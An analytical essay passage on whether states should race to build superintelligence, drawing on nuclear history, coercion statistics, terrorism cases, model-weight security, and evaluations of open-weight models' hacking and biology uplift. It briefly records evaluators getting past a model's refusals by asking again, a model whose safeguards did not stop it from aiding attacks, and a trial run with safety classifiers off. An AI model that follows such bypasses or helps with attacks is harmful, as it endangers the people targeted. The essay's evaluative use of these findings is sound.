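James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, hoped the atomic bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket, then made no concessions on Romania or Bulgaria. Over the next few years, communists loyal to Moscow took full control of both countries and of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union did withdraw its troops from northern Iran in 1946. President Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

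In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber used against Hiroshima, to Britain, but these aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs. Western planes flew in food and coal for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. *Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) classes this as a case of deterrence, in which the United States was trying to stop the Soviet Union from going further. The American nuclear monopoly may have kept the blockade from turning into a war, although it did not prevent the blockade itself. Soviet pilots harassed the transport planes but did not set out to shoot them down.

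The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American nuclear monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because he didn't want to look frightened. A technological lead can therefore make a rival more stubborn in negotiations.

The monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The United States had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, and assembling one took a team of specialists about two days. Truman was shocked when he learned in April 1947 how few there were. He had also sent most of the wartime army home, while the Soviet Union kept large forces in the middle of Europe. A supporter of racing could reasonably say that the monopoly shows only what a few bombs can do, and that real superiority might have achieved more.

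The American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American design. Eight weeks earlier, the CIA had judged that the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in mid-1953.

### Why the United States did not attack first

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. In January 1946 General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a truly realistic United States would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country could become a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

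The military case for such a war was weak. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It also concluded that the attack alone would not bring surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe. If the United States had started a world war this way, it would still have had to fight on the ground.

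Officials also doubted that allies or the American public would support an unprovoked attack, and many thought it plainly immoral. Truman said in September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. That month, the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week.

Aschenbrenner's plan for American superintelligence requires the United States to impose terms on its rivals while it is ahead. The United States had a chance to try this in the 1940s, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and chose not to. A government that could disarm its rival without killing millions of people would have fewer reasons to hold back, but it would still have to decide to attack a country that had not attacked it.

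### Whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way

Political scientists call a threat "compellent" if it is meant to make another state change what it is doing or give something up. A deterrent threat is meant only to prevent an action. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear coercion, examines 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Some involved several challengers, which gives 242 pairs of challenger and target. It counts a threat as successful if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

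| Comparison | Success rate with the nuclear advantage | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Challenger has them and its target does not | 16% | 33% |
| Challenger has them, after adjusting for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| The same, against targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |

The adjusted figures allow for differences in conventional strength, the stakes of the dispute and other factors. The gap between 29% and 41% could easily be due to chance, so the results don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they also provide no evidence that the weapons help. Nuclear weapons did not help Britain get Argentina out of the Falklands without a war in 1982, or help the United States free its hostages in Tehran.

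Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this to the limits of nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb can't free a hostage, and it would ruin a disputed city that the attacker wanted to seize. The attacker would also face worldwide condemnation, which it would rarely accept unless its survival was at stake. Targets know this, so they don't believe the threat.

The data include no American threats from the years of the US nuclear monopoly, so they can't show how well that advantage worked. The explanation may also fit AI less well. A state could threaten to use AI to switch off an enemy's radar, and that threat would be easier to believe because carrying it out would destroy nothing the state wanted to keep and other countries might object much less.

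In Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014), the political scientists Matthew Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger made a different objection to an earlier version of the findings. They used the same data for the years since 1945 to count how often states made threats. Nuclear states made roughly one threat per 1,000 opportunities, and other states made one per 16,000. Nuclear states therefore got their way more often overall, even though each of their threats was no more likely to work.

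Comparing how often nuclear and non-nuclear states make threats gives only weak evidence of the weapons' effect, because most nuclear states are great powers with interests in many regions, while most pairs of non-nuclear states have little to quarrel about. When Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for other causes of crises, they found that nuclear states were no more likely than other states to make threats.

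Kroenig and his colleagues also report that no nuclear state ever made a compellent threat against one with more nuclear weapons, but this depends on what counts as a threat. Downes and Glaser include the failed Soviet demands in 1958 and 1961 that Western troops leave West Berlin, when the American arsenal was many times larger.

Downes and Glaser argue that both sides in this debate have mostly been counting the wrong cases. Only six of the fifty pairs with a nuclear challenger involved any threat to use nuclear weapons. They found ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, of which three succeeded: against Japan in 1945, over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and against China in 1969, when the Soviet Union wanted to reopen border talks. They don't claim the threat was the only reason in each case. Japan, for example, also had to consider the Soviet Union's entry into the war.

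They also explain why a large advantage may not show up in the statistics. A state that expects a nuclear threat can avoid the crisis, so the states that end up in one are usually those that care enough to resist. The advantage should matter most when it comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan. This could apply to AI, because a state might learn of a rival's new capability only in the middle of a crisis. But the surprise would work only once, and ten cases are too few to estimate how effective it would be.

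### How AI might give a decisive advantage

People who expect a lead in AI to give a state more than a lead in nuclear weapons usually start with recursive self-improvement, which they think could turn a lead of months into a gap that rivals can't close. The leader could then put millions of copies of its best AI to work on military problems. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two possible results, a "wonder weapon" that could get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems, and scientific and industrial growth fast enough to change the balance of power.

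*The Manhattan Trap* identifies two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The AI must improve extremely fast, or other states could build similar systems or interfere before the leader finished. It must also overcome nuclear deterrence, because a rival that can still destroy the leader's cities doesn't have to obey the leader. This would require destroying the rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stopping nearly all of them afterwards.

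Fearon doubts that AI could do either. In the Perry World House volume, he argues that nuclear weapons matter because they let a state devastate an enemy without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. A richer or better-armed enemy can't change that by building more tanks or growing its economy.

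To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs and destroy them all at about the same time. Suppose the target has 100 such weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, with every attempt independent of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Even if the chance of destroying each weapon rises to 99.9%, there is still about a 10% risk that at least one survives. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon thinks even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

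However, the attempts might not be independent, because a cyberattack on the command system could disable every weapon at once. Fearon replies that states can keep command systems off any network and use printed codes. A cyberattack would also probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

Fearon thinks missile defence is even harder. The target could send decoys and missiles that change course at random. It could also smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, apparently partly because it feared American missile defences. Fearon admits that an AI able to control the minds of enemy commanders would defeat all these measures, but he considers this fanciful.

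Fearon gives good reasons to doubt that a somewhat better AI would cancel a nuclear deterrent, but he says less about very fast improvement. A navy can't build new submarines in a few months, so if a rival's AI improved that quickly, the forces already at sea would have to be enough. Rendall and colleagues cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it is no reason to think an attack on those forces would succeed.

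Some of the countermeasures are also dangerous. Fearon concedes that a missile programmed to need no contact after launch would be dangerous because nobody could call it back. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could go off by accident or fall into someone else's hands. A state might make both itself and its rival less safe by appearing to try to disarm the rival, even if it couldn't succeed.

His argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally. A state with a large lead in AI might still dominate the rest. He accepts that it might also seize territory its nuclear rival didn't consider vital, and that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. These would be serious losses, but far less serious than the permanent defeat that supporters of racing cite to justify a high risk of catastrophe.

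### The losing side's reason to attack

Suppose Fearon is wrong, and the first state to build superintelligence could disarm the others. Supporters of racing need something like this to be true to justify an extreme risk. But a rival can foresee this too, and may go to war before it loses the ability to defend itself.

*The Manhattan Trap* considers three situations in which a state might race without a serious risk of being attacked. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the rival probably wouldn't be racing. The state might try to hide its progress, but it would need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to conceal. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Security good enough to stop spies from stealing the technology would protect the state's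 lead, but it would also make an attack more tempting.

The formula for the value of a race shows when a laggard could be tempted to attack the leader. Suppose the laggard has a 10% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% whoever wins. A successful attack would restore an even race, and a failed one would start a war as bad as catastrophe. If the laggard values its rival's safe win at half its own (an L of 0.5), it gains by attacking only if the chance of success is at least 73%. If it thinks losing is as bad as catastrophe (an L of 0), a 20% chance is enough. So a laggard is most willing to start a war when it believes defeat would be intolerable, which is also the belief that justifies taking the most risk in a race.

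The rival may still decide not to attack. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, stresses that besides having a motive for war, leaders must conclude that an attack would work and be worth the danger. China might be content to let the Americans go first and then copy them. It could also try sabotage, which some strategists hope to turn into a form of deterrence.

The American decision not to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s is only partly reassuring, because the United States was then the leader and expected to remain secure for years. The Soviet Union had more reason to fear the future, but no means of stopping the American programme. A state that fell behind today would have missiles, cyberweapons and a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and that a government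 might take such a risk again to prevent a decisive defeat, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

If Fearon is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to rush. Consistent with this view, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and prepare countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons, rather than stake its security on reaching AGI first. Better-protected nuclear forces would be useful whoever won the race and would make losing it less frightening.

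### Arms races and war

Researchers have tried to measure how often arms races end in war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. But Wallace had counted many pairs of enemies in the two world wars as separate wars. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined such cases and changed the measure of an arms race. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his study had no mutual build-up before them.

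Later studies found a more modest link between arms races and conflict. Susan Sample found one among major powers before 1945 but not afterwards, perhaps because nuclear weapons made leaders more cautious. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison reported that arms races made both military disputes and wars more likely between states that already regarded each other as rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* cites their study to support its claim that arms races can cause conflict.

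Statistics linking arms races to wars can't establish that the races cause the wars. States often arm because they expect a war, and a quarrel over territory can lead to both an arms race and a war. Comparing only pairs of rivals removes part of this problem, but some rivals are much more hostile than others, and the most hostile are probably the most likely to race. A build-up might also prevent some wars while making others more likely, and an average would not show this.

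The studies are an even less certain guide to AI. They identify arms races mainly from military budgets and troop numbers, but most spending on frontier AI comes from private companies. They also include very few confrontations between nuclear powers, and none in which one side expected a new technology to cancel the other's deterrent within a year.

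## What changes if terrorists could get the weapon

A terrorist group can benefit from an arms race without winning it, by waiting until somebody else has built the weapon. It may also have no territory for the race's leader to threaten in return. Whether terrorists are one more reason to hurry, as some people believe, depends on how a small group could get the weapon.

### Three ways a weapon could spread

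Only an industrial state could build the atomic bomb. If the United States had not tried to build it in 1942, Britain or the Soviet Union would probably have built one later, but no terrorist group could have assembled the workforce and factories of the Manhattan Project. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and there is no good evidence that a terrorist group has ever had one. When only states can build a weapon, terrorists add nothing to the case for racing, because a country that holds back risks defeat by another state, and that risk is already part of the race argument.

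The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might try to keep the discovery secret or confiscate the materials, but scientists elsewhere would soon repeat the discovery, and the materials are in every house. Even a country that made the discovery ten years before its rivals could lose its cities once the recipe spread, so a race would only make such a weapon arrive sooner.

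A weapon can also be hard to invent but easy to steal or copy. After a state has paid to develop it, a terrorist group could get it with a single theft. Each additional developer gives thieves another target. Suppose, using invented figures, that each developer has a 5% chance per year of losing its work to thieves. With five developers, the chance of at least one theft is 23% in a year and 92% over ten years.

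| How the weapon spreads | What may happen if the leader holds back | What racing does about terrorists |
|---|---|---|
| Only an industrial state can build it | Another state comes first | Nothing |
| A small group can build it | The danger comes later | Brings the danger forward |
| A state builds it and others steal or copy it | A rival builds it, and thieves rob the rival | Arms them sooner, unless security keeps up |

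### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if its technology makes the devastation of civilisation almost certain unless governments become far better at policing their citizens or cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether our world will become vulnerable.

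For weapons that individuals can use, the argument depends on a simple multiplication:

expected attackers = people able to use the weapon × share of them willing to use it

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, and could not be deterred. That would be more than 8,000 people if everyone on earth had the means, but it might be one or two if only a million specialists did.

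The damage from each attack matters too. Bostrom considers a nuclear bomb that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities might survive, because few groups would make the effort and each success would destroy only one city. If the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions, he expects civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because a single success would be enough to end it.

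Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to attack might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands, and halving the number of willing people makes little difference when the uncertainty is that wide.

Bostrom's more general remedy is surveillance close enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack. He describes a system in which everyone wears a camera and a microphone, and software alerts human monitors to suspicious behaviour. If it cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, but warns readers not to conclude that he thinks they are small.

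A supporter of racing could argue that if only a state with a decisive strategic advantage could impose such policing everywhere, a responsible state should gain that advantage first. But the winner would have to police the inside of nuclear-armed countries, and Fearon gave good reasons to doubt that AI could disarm them. A race also makes it less likely that the surveillance would be in place before anyone invented the weapon, which Bostrom says would be necessary in some scenarios.

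The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had not seen data showing small groups becoming more destructive over time, whether with guns, germs or hacking. He also warned against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. The lack of a trend is a good reason not to build a surveillance state now, but it is less reassuring about the future, because a single discovery could suddenly change what a small group can do.

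### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo found it hard to make such weapons in the 1990s, even though it was determined and had trained scientists, thousands of members and plenty of money. After failing in elections, it set up a weapons laboratory in 1990 and began with biological weapons, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. Members sprayed a bacterial toxin from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the Japanese parliament, but they had made it so badly that it was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Residents complained about the smell and some pets and birds died, but no people were hurt.

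The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto with the nerve agent sarin. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. A month later a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, so a group that only wanted to kill had simpler ways to do it.

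*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on the accounts of key insiders to examine the cult's difficulties with its weapons. The biological work went worse than the chemical work. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, explains that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria."

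NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the cult's failed biological programme a key data point because there are so few cases. Other groups may not fail in the same way. Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failure did not discourage the cult. A group that keeps trying needs help working out what went wrong, and an AI model might be able to provide it.

Bleek counts only one other known attempt by a non-state attacker to make and spread an airborne biological weapon, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before he could stand trial, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his skills and material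 from a state programme meant to protect people from such attacks.

### Soviet uranium and the forecasts of nuclear terrorism

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 was probably the best opportunity terrorists have had to steal nuclear material. Guards went unpaid, and many stores had weak fences and unreliable records. In 1993 thieves took enriched uranium from a naval yard near Murmansk, and the investigator said that potatoes were better guarded. The Soviet biological programme also left thousands of specialists who needed work. Aum Shinrikyo recruited widely in Russia, and a senior member's notes included a question about the price of a nuclear warhead.

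The United States helped Russia and its neighbours secure their weapons and materials, under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. In 1994 American teams flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. Police in several countries caught smugglers with smaller amounts. No terrorist group is known to have obtained enough for a bomb.

In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the political scientist Graham Allison judged that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar's office surveyed 85 specialists, who on average put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29%. More than twenty years later, no such attack has happened.

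The political scientist John Mueller thinks the task was always too hard. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he listed 20 obstacles that a terrorist group would have to overcome. If it had an even chance with each of them, its chance of overcoming all 20 would be

0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

But the obstacles are not independent, because a group skilled enough to overcome the first ten is probably better than average at the rest. Several groups could also try more than once. The calculation still explains why a plan with many necessary steps is less likely to succeed than it sounds.

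Allison can answer that his forecast was conditional, and that governments changed the path by locking up the material. Few terrorists may have wanted a nuclear weapon enough to spend years on it when guns and ordinary explosives were available. The absence of an attack could also be luck. A risk of 29% per decade leaves a 50% chance of no attack in twenty years, so the absence of an attack since 2005 is only about twice as likely if the true risk was close to zero than if it was 29%. That absence is stronger evidence against Allison's higher figure.

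If terrorists failed to build a nuclear weapon because the work was hard, an AI model that made the work easier would remove that protection. If they failed because governments guarded the material, the lesson is to guard the models. We cannot tell from the record which explanation is right, but securing uranium cost little compared with the danger. Congress authorised up to $400 million for the Nunn-Lugar programme in its first year, and the spending did not delay any American weapons.

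### Costly to train and cheap to copy

Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars and huge data centres, so no terrorist group could do it. In that respect AI resembles the atomic bomb. But a trained model is a set of files, and copying them costs almost nothing.

Stealing a model also achieves more than stealing a bomb design. Soviet spies took American plans, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories. Bostrom, following Holloway, thinks the spying saved it at most a year or two. A thief who takes a model's weights has the finished product and can rent the chips to run it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers only. Within about a week, somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

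In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways of attacking a laboratory to steal its models' weights. They also described five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states when they make a theft a top priority. They thought no company could reach the highest level at the time. Keeping weights from terrorists should be easier than keeping them from China, but if a state steals a model, it may leak again from that state.

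Some developers publish their models' weights, so a terrorist would not have to steal them. These open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and the lag is roughly how long a terrorist would have to wait for an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January on its general index of capability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

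In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a task it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

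DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got around this by asking again. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's. AISI adds that once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer monitor or ban its users.

| Test | Date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
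| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, simulated company network | July 2026 | up to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and is for a newer model, GLM-5.3. Some evidence suggests that the real gap is longer than the table shows. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. Its safeguards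 did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Even if the true lag is a year, AI most resembles the weapon a state builds and others copy, but some biological tools may be closer to Bostrom's easy weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a fairly small model trained on specialised biological data can do advanced design work, so a group would not need a frontier developer's budget to train one.

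### How much a model helps a novice

Someone would still have to do laboratory work to turn a model's knowledge of biology into a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps with that work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

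The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together simulated the work of making a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

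Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, where a value below 1 would mean AI was a hindrance. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. It also left out some difficulties that a terrorist would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

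In the trial, the clearest benefit was in growing cells, a hands-on task, although Danzig's account of Aum Shinrikyo suggests that AI would help most with book knowledge and least with practical skill. The models did worse on a task that depended on analysing DNA sequences, where they often gave wrong answers. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Better models could correct such errors, so the errors offer less lasting protection than a lack of practical skill would.

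AI already helps much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

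Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models and users are both improving. The best model in the trial was probably GPT-5, which participants could use only for the last two weeks or so. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, and by April 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The trial is therefore useful evidence about the kind of model anyone could download in spring 2026, although the index measures general ability, not biology. It is much weaker evidence about the best closed models of late 2026, and no comparable laboratory trial of those has appeared.

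### Whether defenders need the leader to hurry

Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that if attackers will get a dangerous capability within months, defenders need it first so that they can repair software and prepare treatments. A leader that slows down might leave defenders less time. AISI describes the open-weight lag as preparation time for defenders.

The time available is

preparation time = date attackers get the capability − date defenders get it

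Suppose a closed model reaches some capability in July and an open-weight model reaches it the following January, which gives defenders six months. If the closed model's developer hurries and gets there in May, defenders have eight months, but only if the open-weight developers still get there in January. If those developers learn from the closed model's developer, they may get there in November. Defenders then still have six months, and everyone has lost two months for preparations that do not depend on the model, such as stockpiling medical supplies.

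The evidence is mixed on whether followers speed up when the leader does. Closed models improved rapidly at hacking up to February 2026, yet AISI found that the open-weight lag had shrunk. But in April two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and later results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 suggest that open-weight developers did not match those jumps at once. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, may help explain Kimi K3's weakness. If distillation passes on general ability better than the hardest hacking skills, a leader can lengthen the defenders' head start by restricting access to those skills, without speeding up its own development.

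Defenders also have to be able to use the time. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says open-weight models help with this, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the critic Papadatos calls Delangue's claims overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Two more months do little for a hospital with old software unless somebody pays to replace it.

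Biological defences take longer to develop than software repairs, so a few months gained at the frontier matter even less. Bostrom recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones, or at least shortening the interval between them. That is a reason to speed up vaccines and disease monitoring rather than everything. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is one attempt to do this. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million.

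### What to spend money on

The terrorist threat strengthens the case for securing model weights more than for any other kind of safety work. Good security also protects a developer's lead. Security measures should be in place before the model is finished, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. A developer that trains a more dangerous model before it can protect the last one is producing research that terrorists could steal.

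A developer can then limit its riskiest capabilities to customers it has checked, and watch for misuse. This protection lasts only until an open-weight model has the same capabilities, but even six months is valuable if defenders use the time. Even then, companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious customers, because a model cannot supply biological materials. Bostrom would limit DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers. RAND recommends several such layers, because no single safeguard can stop everyone.

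Defenders should get new capabilities before the public does, as Zuckerberg also proposed, and developers of open-weight models should delay releasing any model that would greatly help an attacker. The United States cannot arrange all of this alone, because the strongest open-weight models in these tests were Chinese. The White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risk also reportedly do not cover open-weight models.

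Most of these measures take money and staff, and some delay a release, but few require a developer to stop research. Skipping misuse tests to save a few weeks would be a particularly bad decision, because a developer that has not tested a model does not know which capabilities to restrict or which defenders to warn.

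## When restraint is in each rival's own interest

The race argument's fourth premise is that a rival will not slow down just because a developer or state does. Supporters usually defend this premise by calling the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Critics think the race is closer to a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident the other will hold back, and prefers racing otherwise. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a smaller animal alone.

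Changing a single payoff can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The first two rows below show the stag hunt payoffs from Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. If the reward for racing alone rises from 2 to 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

| One side's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival races |
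|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: race | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores one point more in both columns, so a side would race even if it were certain its rival had stopped. The joint race is the only Nash equilibrium. The stag hunt has two equilibria, joint restraint and a joint race, and both sides prefer restraint. The fourth premise is therefore correct for a prisoner's dilemma that the rivals play once, but wrong for a stag hunt if the rival can see the other side's restraint and expects it to last, because the rival's best reply is then to hold back too.

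### How likely catastrophe has to be

Suppose that joint restraint is worth 0 to each side, winning safely is worth W, and catastrophe is worth D, a negative number. Let x be the probability that whoever builds the AI causes a catastrophe. A side that races while its rival holds back can expect

(1 − x)W + xD

It does better to hold back when this is below zero, which happens when

x > W / (W − D)

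If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

The other payoffs require two more assumptions, that losing is as bad as winning is good and that each side has an even chance of winning if both race. With W at 1 and D at −9, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is 5% and a stag hunt when it is 20%.

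| Outcome for one side | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It holds back alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

The threshold does not depend on how bad defeat would be, because a side whose rival has stopped is in no danger of losing. Even if a Chinese victory would be terrible, that is a reason to race only if China races.

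The fear of defeat does affect how much trust restraint requires. If q is the chance that the rival will hold back, a side in this example should hold back when

q > (1 − x)W / (−xD)

If the risk of catastrophe is 11%, a government has to be 90% sure that its rival will stop before stopping too. It has to be 44% sure if the risk is 20%, and 26% sure if the risk is 30%. If it thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe, however, it has to be 80% sure when the risk is 20%. Such a government can still be in a stag hunt, but it will need much better evidence that its rival will stop.

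### Costly pauses and extra rivals

So far the calculation has set the losses from a joint pause at zero, which is unrealistic. Companies would lose revenue, and some patients would die waiting for medicines that AI could have helped discover. A pause might also reduce security. In the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. If each side loses k from a joint pause, the threshold becomes (W + k)/(W − D). With k at 0.5, it rises from 10% to 15%. But a pause can also be a net gain if it ends with safe AI that both sides share. If that prospect makes the pause worth 0.5 to each side, the threshold falls to 5%.

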